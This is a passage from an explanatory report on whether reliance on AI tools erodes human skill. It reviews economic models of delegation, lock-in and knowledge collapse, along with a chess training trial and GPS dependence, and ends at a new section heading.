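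The Polish colonoscopy figures show the same pattern, since the doctors did worse with AI than they had without it before it was introduced. But the decline happened within three months. At the example's learning rate of 0.3, even a doctor who used AI for everything would lose only about 7% of their skill in that time, whereas the rate at which doctors found growths unaided fell by about a fifth. Either doctors lose skill several times faster than the example assumes or, more probably, something besides skill changed that winter.

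If people rely on AI because they think the benefits outweigh the later loss of skill, warnings should make no difference, since they already know about the loss. People who expect to leave an occupation soon should also rely on AI more than people with thirty years to go. Caosun and Aral suggest testing this directly by having a firm randomly vary how heavily people use AI and measure their unaided performance every six months. The results may contradict their model's assumption that AI use always reduces skill, which was not true of the people who practised writing cover letters with AI-generated examples. The model also leaves out any new skill a worker might gain, such as judging or directing an AI's work.

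The equations aren't specific to AI. A driver who follows a satellite navigator gets an immediate gain and misses some practice, and so does a clerk who uses an automated accounting system. Caosun and Aral still think AI is different, because it lets users decide what to hand over, whereas earlier tools fixed this in advance. That would put more skills at risk, but a model with a single skill can't show how much that matters.

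### When somebody else decides

A worker who chooses freely can't end up worse off overall in this model, because not using AI is always an option, but a manager's choice can leave the worker worse off. Caosun and Aral give a manager who expects to stay about three years a discount rate of 0.33, and a worker planning a ten-year career a rate of 0.1. They call it an *augmentation trap* when the worker would have done better over time if AI had never arrived. The table applies their equations to the same example as before and values every plan at the worker's discount rate.

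| Who sets the share | Share of work done with AI | Output at first | Output in the end | Skill in the end | Total value to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| The worker | 12.5% | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 10.16 |
| A three-year manager | 26.2% | 1.19 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 9.97 |
| Someone who ignores lost skill | 50% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 8.75 |

In this example the break-even point is 25%, and the manager goes slightly past it. This is a reasoned choice because, at the manager's own rate, the plan is about 7% better than doing without AI. Most of the damage arrives after the manager has left. The calculation favors the manager by assuming that the worker's pay follows output, since a firm might well keep part of the early gain.

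Workers also value skill for reasons their employer doesn't take into account, such as getting another job, running a side project or understanding what they are doing. In the example, if skill is worth more than a sixth as much outside the job as in it, the 12.5% plan makes the worker worse off than having no AI, even though the employer is as patient as the worker. If it is worth a third as much, the worker would choose not to use AI. Caosun and Aral contrast a software engineer in a city with many employers, who has good reason to resist, with one in a company town, who has much less reason to.

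In 1962 the economist Gary Becker set out a reason for employers to ignore this value. A worker who learns a skill that any firm can use may leave or ask for a wage that reflects it, so the firm that paid for the learning gets nothing back. But Singh and colleagues find that where pay scales stop firms from outbidding each other, a firm can attract people by offering work that builds their skills. If workers care enough about this, firms may give them more practice than they would if workers couldn't leave. This mainly helps the more highly skilled, whose extra skill is worth most to the next employer. A firm whose workers couldn't leave would instead give the least skilled the most practice, so that they could take over when AI fails.

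Caosun and Aral also find that a tool can split a workforce. Suppose $\beta$ is well below 1, so that the tool replaces skill more than it draws on it. Beginners then gain most from handing work over, which wears away the little skill they have and makes handing over still more attractive. Experts gain little from the tool, so they keep practising and improve. In the example that Caosun and Aral give, full skill is 5, and workers who start below about 1.67 lose everything while the rest reach their full potential. (Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, also find that small initial differences can lead to very different outcomes, and Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models how imitation can spread reliance through a population until it is hard to reverse.)

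The threshold of 1.67 applies only to a decision-maker who gives no weight to future skill. AI working alone produces 1.5 a year here, against 5 for an expert. A patient complete beginner, who discounts at 0.1, would get a total of 25 from always practising unaided and 15 from leaving everything to AI, and so would keep practising. A manager comparing the same two plans over three years would count 3.5 for practice and 4.5 for AI, and would choose AI. The patient beginner would prefer leaving everything to AI only if the tool alone produced more than half of what an expert does.

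Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) cites a study of customer service agents in which AI raised the productivity of novices and low-skilled workers by 34% and barely changed that of the most experienced. One would expect this pattern from a tool that replaces skill. But the study measured output with AI, which can't show whether the novices were learning.

A junior analyst's memo looks the same whether or not AI wrote much of it, as Brookings points out, so an employer can't see how much practice the analyst has missed. Similarly, a firm that hires fewer juniors saves money at once but finds out many years later that it has too few seniors. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) reports payroll data in which employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the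 same occupations had no comparable gap. The economic cycle may explain some of the gap among young workers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, thinks language models have played only a limited role in young people's difficulties at work.

Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with juniors and seniors, and estimates the losses from running short of seniors. In a scenario with very capable AI agents, a manager with a three-year horizon counts savings of about €36,000 per unit of work and later losses of under €1,000. The same losses are €36,000 at the worker's discount rate, and €190,000 at 2% a year, a rate used for costs that fall on society. The savings would also be worth more at these lower rates, and the firm still comes out ahead on measured output. The figures therefore show how much of the later loss a manager with a short horizon can ignore, but they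 don't show that the firm is making a mistake.

Some managers put short-term results first long before AI. Caosun and Aral cite Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 observation that organisations kept choosing to automate work even when the same system could have kept workers informed. Airlines face a similar temptation, which is partly why regulators require pilots to practise. AI extends the problem to work such as writing memos and computer code, where the finished product no longer reliably shows a person's ability, just as arithmetic homework stopped doing so after the calculator.

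To test this explanation, Caosun and Aral propose paying some managers for short-term output and others for results over several years. If the explanation is right, managers on short-term bonuses will push AI harder and leave their workers with less skill. Giving workers control over their own AI use should also reduce reliance, unless the workers are impatient themselves. A worker whose promotion depends on this quarter's output, for example, may delegate more to AI than is good for them or the firm.

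### Knowing better and clicking anyway

Hamsa Bastani, who led the school mathematics experiment with the unrestricted chatbot, compares an AI tutor to a big jar of cookies in the kitchen cabinet. In the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, she describes a trial with chess clubs that she ran with Stefanos Poulidis and Osbert Bastani. They randomly assigned 216 players to two versions of a training platform for twelve weeks. About half the players were 18 or under, and all had at least a year of training.

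According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the trial's project page, both groups played against a program matched to their level. At important moments, players got an alert that there was a best move to find, but the alert didn't show the move. After moving, they learned whether they had found it and, if not, what it was. One group also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted.

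Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players with a button for on-demand AI help improved by 30%, while players without it improved by 64%. The button group did better during training games but worse in tests without help, and the gap remained in follow-up tests some weeks after the training ended. The damage came from asking for help with positions that were hard but within the player's reach. Asking about trivial or hopeless positions made little difference.

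The players knew the drawback of asking for the answer. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Even so, they asked about five times a game in the first week and eleven times in the twelfth, and by the end they were asking every three or four moves. They also played 24% fewer training games, and many said pressing the button made training feel less rewarding. More motivated players lost less, but stronger players were no better protected than weaker ones.

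This is better evidence than most on AI and learning, because the researchers assigned players at random, followed them for three months and tested them again later. But it doesn't quite isolate self-control, because the button gave players both control over when help came and a stronger kind of help, since the alerts never revealed the move in advance. A third group that saw the best move at times set by the platform would have separated the two. Some of the gap may also come from playing fewer games. The button group still learned something. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, notes that both groups improved more than players without access to the platform, although those players may have differed in other ways.

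A rational player might also knowingly accept a later harm for an immediate gain. The players could earn bonuses of up to $150, and a leaderboard ranked them partly on performance, so a quick win had some value. But in Caosun and Aral's model, people should want less help from a tool that replaces their skill as they get better at a task, and these players asked for more. (Their opponent matched their level, so the games may not have become any easier.) When the researchers asked which kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the button group picked "no tips", the most popular answer. Players who benefited overall from the tips would have no reason to want them removed. The question was hypothetical, and some players may have found the tips annoying, but weak self-control looks like a better explanation than rational choice.

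*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models how temptation affects a junior researcher choosing between a quick project with an immediate reward and a longer one with a larger reward later. AI makes an unskilled researcher more likely to succeed but teaches them nothing. If the researcher has no trouble with self-control, having AI available can't make them worse off, since they can choose not to use it. If they struggle with self-control, it can hurt them even when they never use it, because resisting takes effort, and the larger the reward they turn down, the more effort it takes.

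As an invented example, suppose the researcher succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% with AI, and success is worth 1 on the quick project and 2 on the long one. In a simple case of Fudenberg and Levine's model, resisting temptation lowers a project's value by the square of the immediate payoff given up. Without AI, the long project is worth $0.4 \times 2 - 0.4^2 = 0.64$, which beats 0.4 for the quick one. Once AI is available, the best immediate payoff rises to 0.8. Done unaided, the long project is now worth $0.4 \times 2 - 0.8^2 = 0.16$ and the quick one $0.4 - 0.4^2 = 0.24$. A patient researcher who refuses AI in order to learn will still switch to the quick project, because resisting AI's larger immediate payoff lowers the long project's value more.

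That switch depends on the squared cost, and would disappear if the effort of resisting rose only in proportion to the temptation. Fudenberg and Levine also find cases in which AI leads people to acquire skill by making it less comfortable to stay unskilled, though the researcher is no happier for it. Simpler short-sightedness also does harm. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model people who choose today's effort without thinking about tomorrow's skill, and find that more AI help can lower their long-run productivity. In the worked example, someone who ignores lost skill uses AI for half the work and ends up with three quarters of their old output.

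Bastani suggests making players wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting how many they can ask for. Their reactions would help to tell the explanations apart. People who rely on AI because they find it worthwhile overall would find the delay a nuisance, while people who are struggling to resist using it should welcome the delay.

Like the others, the self-control problem is not specific to AI. Fudenberg and Levine cite evidence of it in social media use, and chess programs could show players the best move decades before chatbots existed. But a chess program tempts only people playing chess, while a chatbot creates much the same temptation for people writing essays, code or difficult emails.

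### When the lost skill no longer matters

Catrinescu describes an obvious objection to all of this, which is that nobody misses the in-house typesetter. If AI becomes good enough, the skills people lose will be worthless, and keeping them up would be wasted effort.

Caosun and Aral's model partly supports the objection. If $\alpha$ in the worked example is 2 instead of 1, the best plan uses AI for 62.5% of the work. The worker's skill falls to 0.375, but output settles at 1.23, above the original 1.00. Caosun and Aral give data entry and templated correspondence as jobs that a firm can gain from handing over entirely, because AI alone produces more than a fully skilled person.

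The model also leaves out improvements in AI. In the original example, output takes about seven years to fall below its old level. If $\alpha$ passes 1.25 before then, output never falls below that level. AI can change a lot in seven years. Singh and colleagues report that AI generated about half of Google's new code in late 2025 and about three quarters in 2026. A worker who expected that pace to continue could reasonably worry less about a loss due in the 2030s.

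The objection succeeds only if the tool is reliable as well as good. Singh and colleagues separate capability, how good the output is when the system works, from reliability, how often it works. With $\alpha$ at 2, taking the tool away cuts output from 1.23 to 0.375, a far bigger drop than in the original example. If the only harm from failures is the lost output, the worker is still better off than without AI as long as the tool is missing less than about 27% of the time. That condition is easy to meet, but it covers only failures that people notice and that come at ordinary moments. Aouad and colleagues find that improving an AI's output without making it more reliable can reduce productivity, because people cut back their own effort by more than the tool adds.

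The skill must also have no other use. If people need it to notice when the AI is wrong, it isn't obsolete, even if they rarely do the work by hand. The same is true if beginners have to learn it before they can learn something harder.

Catrinescu adds the condition that the AI's ability depends on people who practise the skill. A language model learns from their work, and if they stop, it may fall behind as the work changes. By contrast, a lathe goes on working when nobody can turn metal by hand, and the software that replaced drawing boards was written by engineers who still drew by hand. New questions on Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers help each other, fell from more than 200,000 a month in 2014 to about 1,400 in July 2026, although the decline began before chatbots. Catrinescu accepts that AI can generate its own practice where answers are easy to check, so the argument is strongest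 for work such as legal or business judgment, where nobody finds out for years whether a decision was right.

When all these conditions hold, protecting the skill does little for the worker. If AI alone is better and cheaper than a fully trained person, a typist who has kept in practice will lose the job just as surely as one who hasn't. The harm then comes mainly from competition with the machine rather than reliance on it. Reliance does the most damage when AI is good enough that people stop practising, but a practised person would still do better.

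This reasoning doesn't apply to skills that people want for their own sake. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for many years, so the skill that players in Bastani's trial were training would be obsolete if only output mattered. They still spent twelve weeks trying to improve, and those who had pressed the button learned less than half as much.

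## Can a whole society's reliance on AI become hard to reverse?

The chess players with the button could have stopped pressing it in any week of the trial. A profession or a country may find it harder to stop relying on AI, because anyone who returns to unaided work has to relearn a skill that few others practise while competing with people who still use AI. Economists call it lock-in when people stay with a technology they would not choose afresh because leaving it is too difficult or expensive. The obstacle is usually the equipment or training they paid for when they adopted it, but with AI it could be the skill they have lost since.

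Four models from 2026 address this possibility. Nobody has yet tested their main predictions on real people over several years, so their assumptions deserve as much attention as their results.

### When skill and delegation drive each other

The worker in Caosun and Aral's model saw the loss of skill coming and planned around it. Huang and Vishnoi model someone who looks only at results, and who delegates more whenever AI does the work better than they do and less whenever it does worse:

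$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \theta(1-\theta)\,[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta\, p\,\theta]$$

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\, p(1-p)\,[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2]$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's skill, from 0 to 1, $p$ is the share of tasks they hand to AI, and $\theta_a$ is the AI's skill. In the equation for skill, $(1-p)(1-\theta)$ is what the person learns from their mistakes on the tasks they do alone, and $\Delta p\theta$ is what they forget by handing tasks over. In the equation for delegation, $(1-\theta)^2$ is the person's error and $(1-\theta_a)^2$ is the AI's, so delegation rises as long as the AI's error is smaller. The constant $\kappa$ sets how fast people adjust.

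If an employer fixed the share at 20%, with a decay strength $\Delta$ of 2, skill would settle at two thirds of its maximum wherever it started. When people adjust the share themselves, that middle outcome disappears. They end up either with full skill and no delegation, or with no skill and full delegation. The tipping point between the two lies at

$$\theta = \theta_a, \qquad p = \frac{1-\theta_a}{1-\theta_a+\Delta\theta_a}.$$

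With an AI skill of 0.5 and the same decay strength, the cut-off for a person with a skill of 0.5 is delegating one third of tasks. If they delegate slightly more, they eventually lose all their skill, and if they delegate slightly less, they eventually become an expert. The cut-off rises with skill, so beginners can delegate a smaller share of tasks than experts without eventually losing their skill.

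With better AI, more combinations of skill and delegation end in low skill. If the AI's skill rises to 0.8, the tipping point moves to a human skill of 0.8 with only one ninth of tasks delegated. A person who starts with a skill of 0.7 and delegates 15% of their work would become an expert using the weaker AI but lose all their skill using the stronger one.

However, better AI also makes full dependence less harmful. Someone who delegates everything has the AI's error, which is 0.25 for the weaker AI and 0.04 for the stronger, compared with 0 for an expert. As AI improves, more people end up unable to work without it, but each of them loses less accuracy by relying on it.

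These outcomes are extreme partly because the model assumes that practice alone eventually makes anyone perfect and that using AI eventually removes all skill. Huang and Vishnoi relax the second assumption by letting people learn from the AI's output. If people learn from it as strongly as they forget, those who delegate everything end up with half the AI's skill instead of none. There are still two outcomes, but they are closer together. The mechanism disappears only if the quality of the AI's output depends entirely on the user's own skill.

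The assumption that people look only at current results is also too strong, since many of the chess players with the button said they would rather train without it. Huang and Vishnoi show that if people counted even a modest penalty against each delegated task, it would have the same effect as making the AI less skilled, and more of them would become experts. They describe how to estimate the model's constants from real tasks but demonstrate the method only on invented data.

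The model also describes a single person. A society of such people would divide into experts and dependants, and any dependant could recover by practising unaided for long enough. Recovery becomes harder when people follow each other's example.

### Copying successful colleagues

In Lambiotte's model, each person works either with AI or without it. Unaided work is worth the person's skill $s$, which is 1 for an expert, and work with AI is worth $b$ to everyone. Skill grows at the rate $\lambda(1-s)$ while a person works unaided and shrinks at the rate $\lambda s$ while they use AI. From time to time, each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague who works the other way and copies them with probability

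$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,(\text{colleague's payoff} - \text{own payoff}).$$

At the default $\beta$ of 0.8, people favour copying colleagues who earn more, but not strongly. A person has a 60% chance of copying a colleague who earns 0.25 more than they do, and a 40% chance of copying one who earns 0.25 less.

Experts switch to AI only if $b$ is above 1, meaning AI work is worth more than expert work. If nobody lost skill, experts would also switch back as soon as $b$ fell below 1. But with the default values, a population that relies on AI returns to unaided work only if $b$ falls below 0.32.

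Reliance can become hard to reverse because the first person to stop using AI is likely to go back before regaining much skill. They start with almost none, and nearly everyone they meet uses AI. They copy roughly half of those people, so they last about two rounds of reconsidering before going back to it. Skills take about five rounds to adjust, so by then they have regained only a third of full skill. Others will follow only if working with a third of full skill looks better than working with AI.

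Whether a population can return therefore depends on how fast people relearn. If they relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.49, while the speed of forgetting does not affect it. Faster forgetting does make it easier to tip into dependence. With $b$ at 0.6, the tipping point falls from 59% of people using AI by default to 48% if skills fade twice as fast.

Because of this gap between the thresholds, a temporary advantage for AI can have a permanent effect. Lambiotte simulated 10,000 people who mostly worked unaided while AI was worth 0.6. The simulation then raised AI's worth to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and later returned it to 0.6. When the advantage lasted 15 rounds, people always went back to unaided work. When it lasted 16, they stayed with AI in 30% of the runs, and when it lasted 17, they always stayed. If people reconsider how they work about once a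 week, 17 rounds is about four months. In the runs where people stayed with AI, nearly everyone ended up earning 0.6, down from close to 1 before the temporary rise.

Under the same equations, the lock-in could be reversed if everyone stopped using AI at the same time for five weeks. Someone who works unaided for five weekly rounds regains 63% of full skill, which is already worth more than AI at 0.6, so each person would do worse than with AI only during those few weeks. The population gets stuck because people decide individually whether to work unaided, and those who try soon give up. Schools, airlines and regulators can decide for many people at once, as aviation regulators already do when they require pilots to practise. The losses would be much larger for a skill that takes years to relearn, such as surgery, and recovery would be harder still if nobody remained to teach it.

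Whether reliance on AI can be reversed also depends on who still has the skill. Lambiotte compared populations in which 70% of people used AI and average skill was 0.6. If all the people who worked unaided were experts, the population returned to unaided work. If most of the skill belonged to AI users, everyone ended up using AI. A given amount of skill had about three times as much influence when a non-user held it, because an AI user's skill was fading and none of their colleagues could see it. A survey that measured only average skill and the share of people using AI could not distinguish between these populations.

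Several realistic additions to the model make lock-in less likely. In the runs with a temporary price cut, people switched at random 2% of the time, out of curiosity or because a tool was unavailable. This narrows the range of $b$ in which lock-in can occur from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82. AI work may also lose value when everyone produces similar things. If it loses 0.3 once everybody uses AI, people stop using AI when $b$ falls below 0.62 instead of 0.32. Lock-in is also less likely if skilled people get more out of the tool. Lambiotte did not fit the model to data and says the exact thresholds depend on the rule by which people copy each other.

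### A collapse at 85% of human ability?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a more specific claim. They argue that once AI reaches about 85% of expert ability, human ability doesn't just decline but collapses. Their equations are similar to Huang and Vishnoi's, with an added term for social pressure:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma(K-H)D(1-D) + \delta D^2(1-D)$$

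Here $H$ is human capability, $D$ is the share of work people delegate and $K$ is the AI's capability, all between 0 and 1. People learn by practising, at rate $\alpha$, and forget by delegating, at rate $\beta$. They delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate. The small number $\varepsilon$ lets people relearn even if $H$ falls to 0.

In their simulations, people kept more than 80% of their capability as long as $K$ was below 0.80. They kept 59% at 0.85, 16% at 0.90 and less than 5% at 0.95. Park and colleagues then averaged AI scores on four professional tests, including medical and bar exams, and divided them by the scores of human experts. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025. If the threshold were real and the tests were a good measure of $K$, AI would have passed it by March 2023.

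The figure of 0.85 depends on choices in the simulation. In the equations, a population that starts near full skill stays there for any $K$ below 1, and a supplementary calculation that starts people at 0.95 gives the same result. The collapse at 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 people who start at an average skill of 0.8 and already delegate a tenth of their work, so an AI at 0.85 is better than most of them from the start. Park and colleagues attribute the early collapse to random fluctuations, which do matter in a group of 100. But when they tested the threshold's robustness, they varied the speeds of learning and forgetting, social pressure and how much work AI could do, but not the starting skill.

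They also estimated how fast people forget in four areas, using the formula $\beta = -\ln(1-\text{loss})/t$, where $t$ is how long people used the tool.

| Skill | Loss | Time with the tool | Forgetting rate | What the loss figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | Students with a chatbot compared with students without one |
| Finding growths in the bowel | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week | Polish doctors before and after AI arrived |
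| Finding one's way | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month | A correlation among 13 drivers |
| Navigating an aircraft | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month | The share of pilots who failed a task |

These numbers are much weaker evidence of lost skill than they look. The students were learning new mathematics, so they hadn't forgotten anything. Several other things changed at the Polish clinics that winter. A correlation can show that heavier users of satellite navigation declined more than lighter users, but not that anyone lost 30% of their ability. A 38% failure rate among pilots doesn't mean that each pilot lost 38% of the skill. That figure matches the six of sixteen pilots who flew the wrong heading in the simulator study by Casner and colleagues, which had no earlier scores for comparison.

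Park and colleagues say that the rates differ by a factor of about 25, but they compare a rate per session with a rate per month. When both are measured per month, the doctors' rate is more than 40 times the pilots' rate. Each estimate also uses a single observation, so the formula would have fitted any loss perfectly, as they acknowledge.

Park and colleagues' main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of fifteen-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Their model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores. It uses the share of people online in each country as a stand-in for the share of thinking that pupils delegate, but a pupil who is online may be copying homework, watching lessons or playing games. Countries also changed in many other ways as they came online. The data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so they contain almost nothing about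 generative AI.

The test also leaves out the part of the model that produces the collapse. It used internet use in place of delegation, so only the capability equation had to fit the data. The threshold depends on the delegation equation, in which people hand over more work as their skill falls, and the school scores provide no evidence about that.

Even the good fit is less impressive than it seems. Two simpler models fitted the scores slightly better, but Park and colleagues preferred theirs because it has only 3 adjustable numbers, compared with 16 and 30. On a standard measure that penalises extra adjustable numbers, where lower is better, their model got 521 and the other two got 547 and 541. But a model with three shared numbers can match both Indonesia and Finland only if it starts each country at its own level. The fifteen starting levels probably came from the data and were not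 counted in the penalty. Counting them would add about 69 points and put the model last.

The claim that the collapse is practically irreversible has a similar problem. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. With their default values, they estimate that getting from zero to half of full capability without AI would take about 2,000 units of time. They calculate this as if learning stayed as slow as it is at the start, but in their equation it speeds up as skill returns. Solving the equation gives about 92 units. People who delegate everything lose nine tenths of their capability in about 77 units, so if that loss took a decade, getting back to half of full capability would take about twelve years, which is long for any profession but far short of centuries. Getting people to stop using AI is the harder problem, as in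 Lambiotte's model.

Park and colleagues fairly call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis". Their simulations of remedies are less encouraging than their summary. Making people do 20% of tasks without AI leaves them with 92% more capability than no intervention, but that means 0.31 instead of 0.16. Keeping their capability slightly above half requires them to do 40% of tasks without AI.

### When personal advice wears away shared knowledge

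When people lose a skill, others may also be harmed. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, useful to everyone, from knowledge about one's own situation. An investor, for example, needs to know how bonds and shares work and how much risk they can personally bear. People usually learn both kinds at once, by reading, asking and making mistakes.

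A software engineer who tracks down a rare fault benefits from the repair. Explaining the fault on a public forum helps thousands of others but brings the engineer little. Economists call this effect on others an externality, and people tend to do too little of anything that mostly benefits others. When an AI gives good personal advice, people have much less private reason to make the effort themselves, so they also produce less of the knowledge that others would have used. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that traces the fall in activity on Stack Overflow to chatbots, and a similar pattern on Wikipedia in subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

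In their model, the stock of shared knowledge $X$ changes from one generation to the next according to

$$X_{t+1} = \left[\Sigma^2 + \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda_G I e_t}\right]^{-1}.$$

Here $e_t$ is the effort each person puts into learning, $I$ is the number of people who pool what they learn, and $\lambda_G$ is how much each unit of effort adds. The term $\Sigma^2$ measures how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date.

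As an invented example, suppose $\Sigma^2$ is 0.05 and each generation's effort adds 1. Shared knowledge then stays at 4. If people permanently halve their effort, it settles at about 2.9. If they stop, it falls to 0.8 after twenty generations and keeps falling towards zero. So lower but steady effort doesn't cause a collapse.

Shared knowledge collapses only if people put even less effort into learning as it shrinks. In the model, this happens because knowing your own situation is worth nothing without shared general knowledge, just as a doctor who has noted every symptom can't treat a disease that nobody understands. As shared knowledge shrinks, people have less reason to learn about their own situations, so they make less effort, and shared knowledge shrinks again.

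Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this spiral can reduce shared knowledge to zero only if effort responds very strongly to its rewards, with an elasticity above 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% cut in the reward for learning reduces effort by about a third. Above 4, a society that starts with too little shared knowledge eventually loses all of it, and better AI raises the amount needed to avoid this. If the AI is accurate enough, shared knowledge falls to zero from any starting point. At lower elasticities, shared knowledge falls as AI advice improves but stays above zero. Professions that require everyone to train for years are probably in this safer group, because individuals can't cut their effort very far.

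The baseline model also assumes that AI contributes nothing to shared knowledge. This is doubtful, and Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention that AI has helped design new proteins. When they let AI generate some knowledge, the worst outcome is little shared knowledge instead of none.

The milder result is easier to believe. Even without a collapse, beyond some point more accurate personal advice makes people worse off in the long run, because each improvement helps less while the shared knowledge the advice displaces becomes more valuable. This result still assumes that AI adds little general knowledge, but it doesn't require an extreme response.

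One possible response is *garbling*, which means deliberately making AI advice less precise. Robbins describes its two phases in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*. AI would give no personal recommendations until people had rebuilt the stock of knowledge, and a regulator would then cap its accuracy at the level that is best in the long run.

In a very large community where collapse is possible, the best accuracy according to the formulas is at least 80% of the accuracy that causes collapse. A regulator who aimed for that level would therefore be close to the collapse threshold without knowing exactly where it was. The policy would also give patients and investors worse advice than an available system could provide, for the benefit of people in the future. Every supplier would have to comply, since users would otherwise switch to a more accurate assistant.

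A less painful remedy in the model is to improve how people share what they learn. Pooling knowledge among more people always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, but in large communities, squaring the number of people only doubles the AI accuracy the community can tolerate.

Robbins objects that everyone in the model is the same and lives for one period. Real societies have overlapping generations, including older people whose main contribution is passing on what they know. Robbins borrows from anthropologists who explain long human lives by the help grandmothers give the young. A retired surgeon doesn't teach to solve a problem of their own, so AI advice doesn't remove the reason to teach. If such people always add something to shared knowledge, it can't fall to zero.

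If older experts in the invented example keep adding 0.1 per generation, a tenth of the original effort, while everyone else stops, shared knowledge settles at about 1.4, roughly a third of where it started. This supports Robbins, because a small steady contribution preserves a lot. But most of the knowledge is still lost, and the example assumes a steady supply of experts, which would run out if young surgeons stopped learning. Robbins proposes paying senior experts to check and correct AI output, which would help preserve what they know but would not train their successors.

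### Which results depend on AI?

Any tool that takes over practice, not just AI, can lock people in through lost skill if they judge by current results or copy their colleagues. Lambiotte gives satellite navigation and automated flight planning as examples of tools that erode skill this way. If the model is right, earlier tools probably locked some people in too. Few of them minded, because satellite navigation beats most people's unaided navigation and they would choose it again. In the model, this is the case where $b$ is above 1. Lock-in does harm when people have drifted into using a tool that is worse than practised people, or when a tool that was better becomes unreliable or expensive. For work that AI already does better than experts, the main danger is that it gets worse or becomes unavailable.

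A better calculator or map would also enlarge the region that ends in low skill, just as better AI does. But calculators stopped improving once they were good at arithmetic. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, if AI keeps improving, someone who was heading for expertise can later end up on the low-skill side of the tipping point without changing their habits. This supports the view that AI amplifies dependence, though other technologies have kept improving too.

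AI's breadth is a clearer difference from earlier tools. Park and colleagues argue that calculators are safe because they take over only a tiny share of thinking. In a version of the model with two skills, people who hand one skill to a tool can spend the time they save on the other, and may end up more capable overall. That benefit disappears when AI becomes good at both. In Lambiotte's terms, breadth would matter most if it slowed relearning, for example because teachers and related skills had been lost too. No experiment has shown that it does, and Cash and colleagues give reasons to expect losses to stay narrow.

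AI might also make reliance easier to reverse. Satellite navigation doesn't teach people to read maps, but a chatbot that teaches well could help people relearn skills faster. In Lambiotte's model, faster relearning raises the return threshold more than any other change.

The loss of shared knowledge is the result that depends most on AI. Calculators and search engines gave everyone the same general answers, while an AI assistant can tailor its answers to one person's case. Doctors and financial advisers have always done this too, but they cost enough that most people still had to work out many things for themselves. AI makes personal advice cheaper and more plentiful, so the loss of shared knowledge could be new in scale. This result also relies on the least certain assumptions about how people and AI produce knowledge.

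Several measurements could show whether any of this is happening.

| What to measure | What would support the model | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| How fast people regain a skill after months without AI, compared with how fast they lost it | Slow relearning, with many people going back to AI before they recover (Lambiotte) | Most people recover within weeks |
| How many people return to unaided work after a price rise, an outage or a ban | Most stay with AI although they did better before they adopted it (Lambiotte) | People switch back as soon as AI is worth less than their old work |
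| Unaided skill over several years, after randomly delaying some people's access to AI | People separate into a skilled and an unskilled group, and a short delay moves some from one to the other (Huang and Vishnoi) | Early reliance makes no difference once starting skill is the same |
| Unaided skill among similar people who use weaker and stronger AI | A sudden drop beyond some level of AI capability (Park and colleagues) | A gradual decline, or none |
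| Effort to learn, and contributions to shared resources, when researchers vary the accuracy of personal advice | Effort falls more than four times as fast, in percentage terms, as its reward (Acemoglu and colleagues) | A weak response, or people using the time they save to contribute more |

Relearning speed is probably the best thing to study first, because it would help settle the question in several of the models and takes months to measure instead of decades. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial already comes close to measuring it, and repeating the trial with doctors who have used AI daily for five years would show much more.

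## Does it matter that someone else runs and adjusts the tool?

In Lambiotte's simulation, a few months of unusually good value from AI were enough to lock people into using it. A company could create such a period by charging less than its service costs to run, then raise the price once people had lost the skill to do without it.

People rent an AI assistant or use it free, and the supplier updates it remotely and usually benefits if they keep coming back. Someone who has lost a skill by relying on the assistant therefore depends on the company as well as on the software. The maker of a pocket calculator, by contrast, is paid once and can't alter the calculator after the sale, so it adds in the same way until it breaks.

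People have long depended on things that others run. Power companies run the grid, and the US government runs the GPS satellites. Search engines are the most similar to AI assistants, since the company behind one can change the order of results at any time and usually makes most of its money from advertising.

The United States' reliance on GPS shows how far a country can come to depend on a system that one party runs. In a study commissioned by the US standards agency, NIST, the research institute RTI drew on nearly 200 experts, surveys of users and economic models. It estimated that GPS had brought the country about $1.4 trillion in benefits since the 1980s, and that losing it would cost an average of $1 billion a day. An outage of several weeks in the April and May planting season could cost up to 50% more. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *DOC Study on Economic Benefits of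 GPS*, officials had asked about a 30-day outage, which would cost $30 billion at the average rate.

A year at that rate would cost $365 billion, about a quarter of the total benefit from GPS over more than three decades. The share is so large partly because far more people use GPS now than in the 1980s. Another reason is probably that RTI measured the benefits against the technologies people would have used instead, and a farmer who loses the signal in April has no time to switch to them. As with electricity, the sensible response is to keep a backup.

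### When access stops

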